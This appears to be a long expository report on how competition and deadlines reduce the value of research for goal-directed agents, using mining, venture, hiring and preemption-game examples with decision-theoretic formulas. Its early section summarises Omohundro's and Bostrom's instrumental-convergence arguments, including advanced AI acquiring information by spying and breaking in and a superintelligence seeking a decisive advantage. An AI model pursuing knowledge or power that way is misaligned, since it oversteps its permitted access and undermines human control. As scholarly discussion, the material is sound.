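# Competitive time pressure and the opportunity cost of research for goal-directed AI agents

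## Why goal-directed agents gather knowledge, and what it costs them

An agent is goal-directed when it picks its actions for the outcomes it expects from them. People, companies and some AI systems are goal-directed. Such an agent usually does better if it learns about its situation before it acts, but learning takes time, and another agent may act first.

Suppose a mining company is considering a plot of land. It currently estimates a 60% chance that the plot contains ore. If it claims the plot, it must build a mine, which will earn $100 million if there is ore and lose $60 million if there isn't. It could instead spend a year drilling test holes, which would show whether there is ore, and then claim the plot only if there is. A second company is considering the same plot, and whichever company files first gets it.

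The drilling is research in the broad sense of any information gathering that uses time or resources, whether the agent does it before acting or instead of acting. This includes experiments, observation, and thinking longer about facts the agent already has. The opportunity cost of research is what the agent gives up by learning instead of acting. For the company, that is a year's delay in the mine's income and perhaps the loss of the mine itself, in addition to what it pays for the drilling.

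Agents also learn by acting. A commuter who tries a new road learns how long it takes while still getting to work. Exploration means trying an uncertain option partly to learn about it, and exploitation means taking the option that now looks best. Exploration has an opportunity cost too, since the old road might have been quicker that morning.

### What a piece of information is worth

Suppose there is no rival and the survey is free and instant. Without the survey, the company's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = $36 million if it claims and zero if it walks away, so it claims. With the survey, it claims only when there is ore, and its expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 = $60 million. The $24 million difference is the value of information, which is the expected payoff of deciding with a piece of information minus the expected payoff of deciding without it.

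In general, write E for a piece of research and e for each result it might give, with probability P(e). Let EU(a) be the expected utility of an act a, which is its payoff averaged over the ways the world might be, and let EU(a | e) be the same average once the agent has taken result e into account. Then

VOI(E) = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

The first term is the average payoff of an agent that sees the result and then picks its best act. The second is the payoff of an agent that picks now.

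For a lone ideal agent, this quantity is never negative. Before the research, some act a* has the highest expected payoff, EU(a*). The agent can still do a* afterwards, whatever it finds. If it always did so, its expected payoff would still be EU(a*), because the revised expectations, averaged over all the possible results, equal the original one. Choosing the best act for each result can only match or improve on that payoff, and it improves on it whenever some possible result would make a different act strictly better.

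A result that couldn't change the decision is worth nothing. In the mining case, claiming beats walking away at any estimate above 37.5%. A cheap aerial reading that could move the company's estimate only to 50% or 70% would have no value, because the company would claim either way.

Ramsey (1990) gave the proof in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note he left unpublished when he died in 1930. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits Janina Hosiasson with publishing it in 1931, well before I. J. Good's 1967 paper, the version philosophers of science usually discuss.

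All of them assume that the information is free, meaning that getting it involves nothing the agent counts as a cost, including delay. The proof also requires that the research not change the facts on which success depends. For example, drilling must not use up the ore. The agent must also maximise expected utility and revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Pettigrew notes that the conclusion differs under some rival decision theories, such as those that give separate weight to risk.

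Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds two more idealisations that often fail in practice: the model assumes that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see into its mind. The second assumption matters when others are involved. For example, an insurer may refuse to cover a customer who has already seen the result of a medical test, in which case the customer would have done better not to look, even if the test was free.

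Philosophers disagree about whether such cases refute the principle. On the standard Bayesian view, as Wheeler summarises it, the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, and once that cost is counted, the agent can weigh it against the benefit of a better choice. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, thinks the general claim is false and looks for the fault in its presuppositions. The disagreement hardly matters for the mining company, because if a rival files during the year of drilling, the loss is a cost of delay on either view. The standard view looks less convincing when a rival reacts to what the agent knows, because then the knowledge itself causes the loss, and even an instant survey would cause it.

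### Why almost any goal gives a reason to learn

The formula applies whether the payoffs are measured in dollars, lives saved or games of chess won, so better information would help the agent choose in each case. This is the basis for the well-known claim that advanced AI systems will seek knowledge whatever their designers built them to do.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives an early form of the argument. Omohundro defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, and the drives he expects in goal-seeking systems include modeling their own operation and improving themselves. His recurring example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he points out that a system that improves the rate at which it learns will perform better forever after. The chess robot would need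 to make such an improvement only once to benefit from it in every later game.

Self-modification gives the robot a second reason for research. A botched change could alter its goals, and it would then behave badly, judged by its current goals, for the rest of its existence. So Omohundro expects such systems to deliberate carefully and study themselves in detail before they change their own code. More generally, research is more valuable to an agent when it can't undo a mistake.

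The argument extends to knowledge of the outside world. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes the chess robot as wanting money for chess books and tutors. He expects systems in general to acquire information through trade and better sensors, and also by spying and breaking in.

Bostrom argues more cautiously, in his instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Better reasoning is one of these goals, and for similar reasons agents "will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information."

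Bostrom gives exceptions to his claim that many kinds of agents would seek knowledge. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own knowledge. An agent that expects nobody to exploit inconsistencies in its beliefs may not bother to fix them. Most important here, an agent might prefer to have less knowledge if acquiring it takes time and effort, or if it takes up storage and processing. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

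Another of his examples shows what happens when research has no opportunity cost. An agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but, as Bostrom observes, the agent will keep testing as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. No amount of checking will make it stop, but a better use of its time or a penalty for each test would.

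The argument for seeking knowledge depends on whether an agent gains more from research than it gives up by doing it. In an advanced AI system, a long horizon and large stakes are supposed to weigh heavily in favor of research.

An agent's horizon is how far ahead a reward still affects its decisions. The discount factor quantifies this as a number between 0 and 1, the weight the agent gives to a reward one period later relative to the same reward now. The closer the factor is to 1, the more patient the agent. At a factor of 0.9 per year, a reward ten years away has 35% of the weight of the same reward today, compared with 90% at a factor of 0.99.

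Suppose a discovery adds one unit of payoff every year, forever, starting next year. That stream is worth 9 units today to the first agent and 99 to the second. If a lasting benefit is delayed by a year, the first agent loses 10% of its value and the second loses only 1%. A patient agent therefore gains more from learning and loses a smaller share of the benefit to delay, which is the main reason to expect long-horizon agents to study hard before they act.

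When the cost of research is fixed, larger stakes can make it worth buying. If the test drilling cost $30 million, the company wouldn't buy it, since the information is worth only $24 million. If the mine's possible gain and loss were ten times larger, the information would be worth $240 million, but the drilling would still cost $30 million. Bostrom describes an extreme case, in which the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and so would put a very high value on improving its own mind.

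### How competition could cancel that reason

Both considerations weaken when someone else can claim the plot first. If the second company is competing again and has a 40% chance of filing during the year of drilling, then, ignoring discounting, drilling before deciding is worth 0.6 × 60 = $36 million, the same as claiming blind. The information would still be worth $24 million to a company that could have it immediately, but waiting for it now also costs $24 million. If the chance of losing the plot is above 40%, the company should claim it without drilling first.

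Larger stakes don't help, because the expected loss grows along with the prize. The tipping point stays at 40% even if every payoff is a thousand times larger. Patience no longer helps in the way it did before, either. A patient agent values a postponed mine nearly as much as an immediate one, but a mine that belongs to someone else is worth nothing to it at any discount factor. If anything, a patient agent has more to lose, since it puts a higher value on the plot's future income.

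In one of the early arguments, Omohundro expects systems to prefer getting resources sooner, partly because they can use them for longer and partly because the first to arrive can keep others out. He derives a drive to explore from the same considerations. The two are compatible as long as exploring means finding new things to claim, but they conflict when the agent has found something and must choose between studying it and taking it.

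Bostrom notes that an agent that starts late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. He adds that other powerful agents complicate the instrumental reasons he describes in ways nobody yet fully understands. He is discussing the acquisition of resources, and doesn't work out what this would mean for acquiring knowledge.

This report tests the thesis that competition can suppress research that an agent with a distant goal would otherwise do. The agent may do less research before it acts (the mild form) or do none and act on what it already knows (the strong form). The agent can still value knowledge in both cases. If a mining company could claim a plot cheaply and survey it afterwards, it would do the same research in a different order. The mining case rules this out only because a claim commits the company to building the mine.

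Rivalry may not always discourage research, since it can also be a reason to do it. Bostrom mentions in passing that a singleton, an agent with no significant rival or opposition, would lack some of the present motives for developing technology, such as those that come from arms races.

Fixed deadlines and prizes that lose value over time also create time pressure, but they affect the value of research differently than rivals do. With a fixed deadline, the agent loses nothing by doing research unless it runs past the deadline. The company can safely drill for a year if its right to claim the plot lapses in fourteen months, but it would forfeit the plot if the right lapsed in eleven. With a prize that loses value, every month of research reduces the payoff. If the mine's value fell by 2% a month, the plan to drill first would still be worth about $47 million after a year, so the company should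 drill.

The danger from a rival depends on what the rival knows and expects, so the company's own actions can raise or lower it. A visible drilling rig may persuade the second company to file. On the other hand, the two companies might strike a deal, which would be impossible if the only threat were a fixed deadline.

A hurried agent can also look just like one that cares little about the future. Suppose two companies each have the exclusive right to the plot for a year, but one has a discount factor of 0.95 per year and the other 0.5. The patient company values drilling first at 0.95 × 60 = $57 million, more than the $36 million from claiming at once, so it drills. The impatient company values drilling first at only $30 million, so it claims without drilling, even though no rival can take the plot that year.

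If the patient company has a 40% chance of losing the plot instead of an exclusive right to it, its figure drops to about $34 million, and it too claims without drilling first. An observer could not tell the two companies apart from their filings alone. But if the observer could call off the rival, the patient company would go back to drilling first, while the other would still claim without drilling.

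## Deadlines, perishable opportunities and the risk of being beaten

The mining company had to choose between a full year of drilling and none. Most research is easier to cut short, so an agent usually also has to decide how long to continue. In the simplest version of this problem, a single agent faces an opportunity that may disappear at any time, perhaps because a rival takes it, and the agent can't affect how likely that is. Rivals who react to the agent need a separate treatment.

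### When to stop

Let W(t) be the expected value of researching for time t and then deciding whether to act. W rises as the agent learns, usually quickly at first and then more slowly.

The hazard rate h is the chance per unit of time that an open opportunity disappears. If it does, the agent is left with L, the value of whatever it can still do. The discount rate r is the fraction by which the agent reduces a payoff's weight per unit of delay, so a discount factor of 0.95 per year corresponds to an r of about 0.05. Research also costs c per unit of time.

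The agent can act now, which is worth W, or continue for a short time dt and then act. If it continues, it pays c·dt. With probability h·dt the opportunity disappears and the agent gets L. Otherwise the agent acts on slightly better information, which is worth W + W′dt, where W′ is the rate at which W is rising. Whatever the agent gets, it gets dt later. So continuing is worth

(1 − r·dt) · [(1 − h·dt)(W + W′dt) + h·dt·L] − c·dt

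Multiplying this out and dropping the terms in dt², which are negligible when dt is small, leaves

W + [W′ − h(W − L) − rW − c]·dt

This is more than W, the value of acting now, as long as

W′(t) > h(W − L) + rW + c

The agent should keep researching while this holds and act once it doesn't. Suppose acting now is worth 50, the hazard is 0.1 per month, the discount rate is 0.01 per month, the running cost is 1 per month, and the agent gets nothing if it loses the opportunity. The right-hand side is 5 + 0.5 + 1 = 6.5, so another month of research must raise the value of acting by more than 6.5. If the agent had a fallback worth 30, the threshold would drop to 3.5.

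*Stopping problems with an unknown state* (Ekström and Wang, 2022) analyses a more general problem, in which an agent watches a noisy signal and gets one payoff if it acts before a random time and another if that time comes first. Moving first is an advantage when the second payoff is lower. If the second payoff is higher, the advantage lies in moving second, and the hazard term in the rule above becomes a reason to wait.

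The rule accounts for only the next moment of research, which is safe if the returns to research diminish steadily. If a test gives no result until it is finished, W′ is zero until the end, and an agent following the rule would never start the test. In that case the agent has to compare whole plans.

### A test that takes one period

The following example is invented for this report. A venture pays +100 if it is good and −100 if it is bad, and declining it pays 0. A free and perfect test takes one period. The agent doesn't discount future payoffs, and it gets nothing if it loses the venture.

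If the agent thinks the venture has a 60% chance of being good, acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Testing first is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 if the venture is sure to remain available. If there is a chance q of losing it during the test, testing is worth (1 − q) × 60, which is more than 20 unless q exceeds two thirds. The same calculation for other starting beliefs gives these limits:

| Chance that the venture is good | Value of acting now | Value of testing with no rival | Chance of loss above which the agent should act now |
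|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | none |
| 0.6 | 20 | 60 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 80 | 1/4 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 90 | 1/9 |

A rival can hurry a confident agent much more easily than a doubtful one, because the confident agent has less to learn and more to lose. In general, if p is the chance that the venture is good, G the gain from a good one and B the loss from a bad one, the limit is

q* = (1 − p)B / pG

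The numerator is the expected loss the test would prevent, and the denominator is the expected gain the agent risks by testing. For the mining company, these were $24 million and $60 million, which gives the 40% limit found earlier.

When the chance is 0.5 or below, acting without testing has an expected value of zero or less, so the agent loses nothing by testing first and no rival can make it skip the test. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar asymmetry in a model where the evidence is free but noisy and the prize disappears at a random time. The agent should claim the prize once its confidence is high enough, but it never gains by rejecting the prize early, because it loses nothing if a prize it doesn't want disappears while it keeps watching. Time pressure from a rival can therefore make an agent accept too soon, but not decline too soon.

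For the same reason, q in the venture example should be the chance of losing a good venture. Ekström and Wang point out that competition would typically remove good opportunities faster than bad ones. Suppose good ventures have a 50% chance of disappearing within a period and bad ones a 20% chance. The agent should compare the 50% with its limit, even though the average chance of losing the venture is only 38%, given a 60% prior that the venture is good. If the agent waits a period without testing and the venture is still available, the chance that it is good has fallen from 60% to about 48%, and the agent should now decline it.

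### Why larger stakes don't justify more delay

Like the mining company's 40%, the limits in the table stay the same if every payoff is a million times larger. The stopping rule shows why. Multiplying W and L by some number k and then dividing both sides by k gives

W′ > h(W − L) + rW + c/k

As the stakes rise, the running cost shrinks relative to the payoffs, but the expected loss from delay doesn't. Suppose the agent has a prior of 0.6, the test costs 15 and the chance of losing the opportunity while testing is one half. At the original stakes, testing is worth 0.5 × 60 − 15 = 15, less than the 20 from acting now. At a million times the stakes, testing is worth almost 30 million and acting now is worth 20 million. But if the chance of loss is 70%, the agent should act at once at either scale, even if the test is free.

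An advanced AI system with a great deal at stake has a reason to devote a lot of resources to research, but the stakes alone don't justify taking longer over it when a rival might take the opportunity first.

Ekström and Wang's solution has the same property. In one of their examples, a company tests a job candidate who may receive another offer. The evidence the company should require before hiring depends on the ratio of the cost of a bad hire to the benefit of a good one, not on the size of either.

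That ratio can make a large difference. If a bad venture lost 500 instead of 100, an agent with a prior of 0.9 should test first unless the chance of losing the opportunity by waiting exceeded five ninths, compared with one ninth before. High stakes may justify a delay if a mistake could do much more harm than success would do good, as with an irreversible disaster.

Large stakes can also favor testing if the agent can pay for a faster test. Suppose the agent with a prior of 0.9 faces a 20% chance of loss per period. It shouldn't run a test that takes a full period, because its limit is 11.1%. A test that took half as long would cut the chance of loss to about 10.6%, just below that limit. Testing would then be worth about 0.5 more than acting now, before the extra cost. At a million times the stakes, the difference is about 500,000, so the agent could pay up to about that much extra for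 the faster test.

The result also assumes that the stakes don't affect how fast the agent learns. They do in the model of Campbell and colleagues, where the signal's average rate of change equals the payoff. If the gain and the loss are both ten times larger, they are easier to tell apart, and evidence accumulates a hundred times as fast.

### What a hazard does to a long horizon

An agent may be able to collect a reward at time t only if the opportunity survives until then. Discounting at rate r multiplies the reward's value by e^(−rt), and a constant hazard rate h multiplies it by the chance of survival, e^(−ht). The product is e^(−(r + h)t), so a constant hazard has the same effect on expected value as adding h to the discount rate.

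The effective horizon is how far ahead a reward still counts after adjusting for both the discount rate (r) and the hazard rate (h). One way to measure it is to add up the weights on a stream of one unit per year, which gives 1/(r + h). An agent with a discount rate of 0.0001 per year has an effective horizon of 10,000 years if there is no hazard. With a hazard of 0.2 per year, this falls to about 5 years. Making the agent more patient would hardly change the figure, since even a discount rate of zero gives a horizon of 5 years.

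Designers of AI systems often use the same equivalence in the opposite direction. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, they usually choose its discount factor. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) explains that this choice is consistent with believing in a known, constant risk, where the discount factor is the chance of surviving each step. A hazard of 0.2 per year corresponds to a yearly discount factor of e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

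An agent rarely knows the hazard exactly, and uncertainty about it makes the distant future count for more. Fedus and colleagues reproduce a result by Sozou (1998) for an agent that assigns exponentially less probability to a hazard the higher it is. If the agent expects an average hazard of k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). With k at 0.2 per year, the chance of surviving ten years is 33%, compared with 14% if the agent were sure that the hazard was 0.2. For fifty years the figures are 9% and 0.005%. The longer the opportunity survives, the more reason the agent has to think that the hazard is low. After ten years its estimate falls from 0.2 to about 0.07 per year.

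Even when the hazard is constant, the cap on the effective horizon applies only to rewards that depend on an opportunity remaining open. Suppose a mine would earn one unit a year forever, and nobody could take it from the agent after it had filed a claim. With a discount rate of 0.0001, the mine is worth 10,000 units on the day of the claim. While the mine is unclaimed, the agent loses an expected 2,000 units per year of waiting to a hazard of 0.2, compared with 1 unit to discounting. The agent still cares about the distant income, but a delay puts all of it at risk.

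The hazard also doesn't reduce the value of knowledge that stays useful after a loss. If drilling teaches the mining company how to read the region's geology, the company can use that knowledge at other sites even if a rival gets this one. In the venture example, suppose the test also yields knowledge worth 15 elsewhere, which the agent couldn't get by acting. With a prior of 0.9, testing is then worth (1 − q) × 90 + 15. The agent should test unless q, the chance of loss, exceeds about 28%, compared with 11% without the extra knowledge.

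Even during intense competition over one prize, a patient agent may have strong reasons to study mathematics or its own design, if what it learns will be useful for thousands of years. But this research takes time that the agent could spend pursuing the prize. If the agent could do the research just as well after claiming the prize, it has no reason to do it first.

### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

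Few tests are perfect, and most evidence comes in gradually. After each piece of evidence, the agent can accept, decline or keep looking. Abraham Wald developed the theory of this problem, known as sequential testing, in the 1940s.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 45% or 55% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the two are equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 55% by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each tail divides them by the same number. In Wald's procedure, the agent flips until the odds reach an upper or a lower limit. To be 90% confident, it must flip until heads or tails is ahead by 11, which takes about 88 flips on average. A lead of 6 gives 77% confidence and takes about 32 flips on average, so going from 77% to 90% takes about 56 more.

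If there is no deadline and every flip carries the same penalty, the best limits don't change over time, because after each flip the agent faces the same problem with a different belief. A constant hazard also keeps the limits fixed, since the danger ahead is always the same, but it makes the agent settle for less evidence.

Ekström and Wang's hiring problem shows how much less. For simplicity, suppose a good hire is worth as much as a bad one costs, and good and bad candidates accept other offers at the same rate. Let ω measure how informative the tests are, and let m be the solution above 1 of the equation

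m(m − 1) = 2(r + h) / ω²

Their solution then tells the company to hire once its confidence that the candidate is good reaches m/(2m − 1). If a year of tests separates good candidates from bad ones by one standard deviation, so that ω = 1, the formula gives these levels:

| Discount rate per year | No hazard | Hazard of 0.2 per year | Hazard of 1 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.98% | 81% | 67% |
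| 0.05 | 92% | 79% | 66% |

Without competition, the patient company hires only when it is nearly certain, while the less patient one hires at 92% confidence. When competition adds a hazard of 0.2, their thresholds differ by only two percentage points, so the hazard removes most of the extra research that came from patience.

This is the mild form of the thesis, in which competition reduces research without eliminating it. Whether the strong form holds, and the agent does no research at all, depends on its initial confidence. In the same model, a patient company that starts out 60% confident should do some testing unless the hazard exceeds about 3 per year, or a 95% chance of losing the candidate within a year. If it starts out 90% confident, it should hire without testing once the hazard reaches about 0.07 per year.

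These results treat the competitor as a fixed risk. Campbell and colleagues studied their problem partly because of a still-unsolved version in which two players compete for an uncertain prize.

### Fixed deadlines, random deadlines and gradual decay

A fixed deadline does not hurt the agent as long as its research finishes in time. When evidence is free and accumulates gradually, such a deadline may even give the agent a reason to take as long as possible. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines an analyst who wants to reject a false hypothesis by a deadline and gets no credit for doing so sooner. The analyst must also keep the risk of rejecting a true hypothesis below a set level. If the measurements have bell-curve noise, the best test never rejects before the deadline, because later measurements could in principle outweigh any earlier ones. With coin flips, the best test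 can reject early, but only when the remaining flips can't change the result.

An agent that doesn't know exactly when its deadline will come should answer earlier to allow for the uncertainty. *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, by Frazier and Yu, adds a deadline to Wald's problem. In its simulations, an agent flips a coin to decide whether it lands heads 45% or 55% of the time. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.001 for each flip, and 2 for missing the deadline, which comes after about 40 flips on average. The best policy is to demand strong evidence at first, accept weaker evidence as time passes, and eventually give the best guess available. When the deadline was made less predictable but kept the same average, the best policy was to answer earlier, because the risk of missing the deadline began sooner.

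They also varied the penalty for missing the deadline from 0.5 to 1,000. As the penalty rose, the best stopping time moved earlier, but only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty. In these simulations the deadline was very unlikely to come much earlier than average, so the agent could avoid most of the danger by answering a little sooner. An agent facing a constant hazard has no such safe period, so it can reduce its risk only by giving up research from the start.

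Frazier and Yu's proof requires that the danger never fall as time passes. It can fall in a contest, for instance if a rival will either file within a month or lose interest for years. If the rival hasn't filed after a month, the agent can be more thorough than before. The proof also requires that missing the deadline be at least as bad as guessing blindly. Otherwise the agent may prefer to run out of time, and it may become more willing to continue as the deadline approaches.

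With gradual decay, unlike either kind of deadline, the agent can always act, but for a smaller payoff. If gains and losses shrink together at 5% a month, expected value falls as it would under a 5% monthly hazard with no fallback. But often only the gain shrinks. If the gain from a good venture fell from 100 to 50 while the loss from a bad one stayed at 100, the agent would need to be 67% confident before accepting, instead of 50%. An agent that was 60% confident should then decline a venture it should have accepted at the start.

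Campbell and colleagues find the same pattern in numerical examples where values change suddenly. A sharp fall in the expected gain raises the confidence the agent needs, while a sharp fall in the expected loss lowers it. So an agent that is running out of time doesn't always require less confidence.

### When a computer should stop thinking

The proof of the value of information assumes an ideal agent that has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Real agents haven't, so they can learn by thinking as well as by observing. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) extends the economist's idea of the value of information to information an agent gains by computing.

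AI researchers began working on the problem in the 1980s because exact calculations often took too long to be useful. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), first presented in 1987, proposes weighing the benefit of more computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's general theory of rational metareasoning treats each computation as an action the agent can choose. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for computing. The agent should stop thinking and act when no available computation has a positive value. This is the earlier stopping rule applied to thought, with the hazard and the discounting included in the penalty for the time a computation takes.

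*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013, dating from the early 1990s) describes a system that worked this way. Horvitz and Rutledge name competition for limited resources as one reason slow reasoning causes losses, though their examples come from emergency medicine. The system, Protos, had to decide whether a patient had a life-threatening breathing problem that called for a dangerous treatment. It calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability that moved closer together as it computed. An emergency physician had supplied the harm from delay, in one-in-a-million chances of death per second.

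In the urgent case, Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the treatment. When the researchers made delay less harmful, it continued for 40 seconds and made the same recommendation, after proving that more computation couldn't change the answer. A full calculation done afterwards for the urgent case also supported the recommendation, but Horvitz and Rutledge note that a full calculation won't always agree with the earlier answer.

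Protos looked only one step ahead, as most such systems do. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains that the exact value of a computation is generally too hard to calculate, so researchers often estimate it by assuming the agent will act immediately afterwards.

That shortcut can make an agent stop researching too early. Suppose an agent has a prior of 0.8 in the venture example and can run quick tests that are right 70% of the time. One bad result would lower its confidence only to 63%, and it would still accept, so a single test has no value. Two bad results would lower its confidence to 42%, and the agent would decline. Planning to run both tests is worth 2.6 more than acting now, but an agent that looks only one step ahead would never run the first, so it could act without research even with no competition.

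Deciding whether to think also takes time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes how Russell and Wefald did part of this metareasoning in advance, so that a system could quickly estimate the value of a computation. It also recounts their proposal to judge an agent by whether it runs the best program its hardware allows, rather than by each separate decision. By that standard, an agent could be well designed for a race even if it acted at once without weighing the value of further thought. More recent work has applied metareasoning to language models, as in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), and to robots, as in *Learning When to Quit* (2021), where a system learns when to stop improving a planned path.

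An agent can also keep an answer ready at all times. An anytime algorithm can stop at any point and return a result, which improves the longer it runs. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) traces the term to Thomas Dean's work on planning in the 1980s and describes how designers plot the expected quality of the answer against computing time. An agent can use this curve to estimate what it would gain by continuing.

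*Locating phase transitions in computationally hard problems* (2010) distinguishes algorithms that run for a set time and answer only at the end, which suit a known deadline, from those that can answer whenever they are interrupted, which suit a random one. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025) presents an interruptible system that identifies objects in images and can give a valid answer at any time, without advance notice of when it must stop.

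An interruptible algorithm protects the agent only if the agent can still use its answer after the interruption. Ekström and Wang's model includes cases in which a random event forces the agent to act immediately. L then equals W in the stopping rule, so the hazard term disappears and the agent has no reason to hurry. An object detector is in this position if it can report its best guess when time runs out. The mining company isn't, because it learns that time has run out only after its rival has filed, when even a perfect estimate of the ore can't get the plot back.

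## Rivals who can move first

A rival also chooses when to stop learning, and its choice depends on what it expects the agent to do, so the risk it poses isn't fixed. If each expects the other to hurry, both may hurry, even when both would do better by taking their time.

### The venture with two agents

Suppose two agents are considering the earlier venture, with its gain or loss of 100 and its free one-period test. Both think it has an 80% chance of being good. If it is good, the first agent to enter gains 100, or each gains 50 if they enter at the same time. If it is bad, each agent that enters loses 100.

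A lone agent would test, since testing is worth 80 and acting at once is worth 60. With two agents, one agent's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival acts now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts now** | 20 | 60 |
| **Agent tests first** | 0 | 40 |

If both act now, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. If both test, they enter only when the venture is good, so each expects 0.8 × 50 = 40. An agent that tests while its rival acts gets nothing, because by the time it knows the venture is good, the rival has the prize.

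Acting now is better for each agent whatever its rival does, so both act now and get 20 each. If both had tested first, they would have got 40 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It is also an example of the strong form of the thesis, since neither agent uses a test that is free and perfect. A promise to test first wouldn't help unless something enforced it, because an agent that breaks its promise while the other keeps it gets 60 instead of 40.

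The result depends on the prior, p. By acting now instead of testing, an agent gains half of a good prize. If the rival tests, the agent gets all of the prize instead of half, and if the rival acts, it gets half instead of nothing. That gain is worth 50p. But the agent also exposes itself to the loss from a bad venture, which it expects to be 100(1 − p). Acting is better when

50p > 100(1 − p)

which means when p is above two thirds. At a prior of 0.6, the expected gain is 30 and the expected loss is 40, so both agents test and each gets 30. A lone agent would test at any prior short of certainty, so the rival has removed research only among agents that were already fairly confident.

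Scaling every payoff still changes nothing, but if a bad venture lost 500, the agents would test at any prior below 91%.

Adding rivals makes it harder for everyone to keep testing. If n agents would share a good venture equally, an agent whose rivals all test should act without testing when its prior that the venture is good is above n/(2n − 1). That threshold is 60% for three agents and 53% for ten. But more rivals also make acting less attractive. At a prior of 70%, two of three agents will act immediately, and the third will stay out because a one-third share of a good venture wouldn't make up for the risk of loss.

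### Preemption games

Economists study contests of this kind as preemption games. In a well-known model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985), two firms decide when to adopt a new technology. Steg (2016) explains in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* that the cost of adopting falls over time, so both firms have a reason to wait, but the first to adopt gets a temporary monopoly. Early on, the technology is so expensive that a firm would rather follow than lead. Later it would rather lead, so each firm tries to adopt just before the other. This moves the first adoption earlier, to the date when leading and following are worth the same.

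Steg's illustrative figures show how much this can cost. Suppose adoption costs 100 at the start and the cost falls by 8% a year. The discount rate is 2% a year, a lone adopter earns 3 a year from the technology, and two adopters earn 1.2 a year each. A firm with no rival would wait about 15 years, until the cost had fallen to 30, and its opportunity would be worth 89 at the start. With two firms, one adopts after about 7 years, when the cost is still 56, and the other follows about 19 years later. Each firm's opportunity is then worth only 28 at the start. The leader ends up no better off than the follower because the extra cost of adopting too early cancels the whole advantage of leading. Economists call this the equalisation of rents.

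Those firms know in advance how the cost will fall, so they have nothing to learn. The same pressure applies when a firm waits for information. If an investment's value moves unpredictably, a firm can watch it for a while before committing, and economists call the right to do so a real option. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, derives the rule for a lone firm, which should invest once the value reaches

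β/(β − 1) × the break-even value

where β is a number above 1 that depends on the interest rate and on how fast and how erratically the value grows. With an interest rate of 4%, no expected growth and a volatility of 20% a year, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the value is twice what it needs to break even. Now suppose two identical firms can make the same investment and the loser gets nothing. Each wants to invest just before the other, and, as Weeds explains, they invest as soon as the payoff is barely positive. Competition has then destroyed the whole value of waiting.

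Weeds's own model shows that this needn't happen. In it, two firms choose when to start research on an invention that only one of them can patent, and while they wait they learn what the patent would be worth. Starting first doesn't guarantee success, because discoveries come at random. Over a range of patent values, if one firm started, the other would start immediately, and both would be in an expensive race. Because they foresee this, both firms may wait longer than a lone firm would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away and the sprint begins.

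A second set of Steg's figures has the same feature. Each firm already earns 0.6 a year, which it loses if the other adopts first, and a lone adopter earns 2.2 a year instead of 3. Without a rival, a firm would adopt after about 23 years. Two rivals can both wait 35 years. Waiting together is worth 41.9 to each, while a firm that adopted earlier would get at most 41.0, because its rival would follow too soon.

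### Learning while the rival is learning

*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models a preemption game with gradual research. The state of the world is either good or bad, and at any moment each of two players can decline, for a payoff of zero, or take a risky action that it can't reverse. The first player to take the risky action gains G in a good state and loses B in a bad one. In either state, taking it second lowers a player's payoff by some amount, and a tie lowers it by less. In the main version, the player who comes second in a good state still has a positive payoff.

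Each player pays c per unit of time to learn until it stops. In a good state, a breakthrough that proves the state is good arrives at rate a. In a bad state, a breakdown that proves the state is bad arrives at rate b. Bai assumes that b is larger than a, so a player becomes more confident that the state is good as time passes without news. If a is 1 and b is 1.5 per year, a player that starts out 60% confident will be about 71% confident after a year without news. Neither player can see what the other has learned or done.

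Each player has a motive to learn and a motive to preempt the other. The motive to learn is strongest when the player is unsure of the state and the rival has dropped out. The motive to preempt is strongest when the rival is still learning, because acting immediately then guarantees first place. If the rival also acts immediately, the player can only tie.

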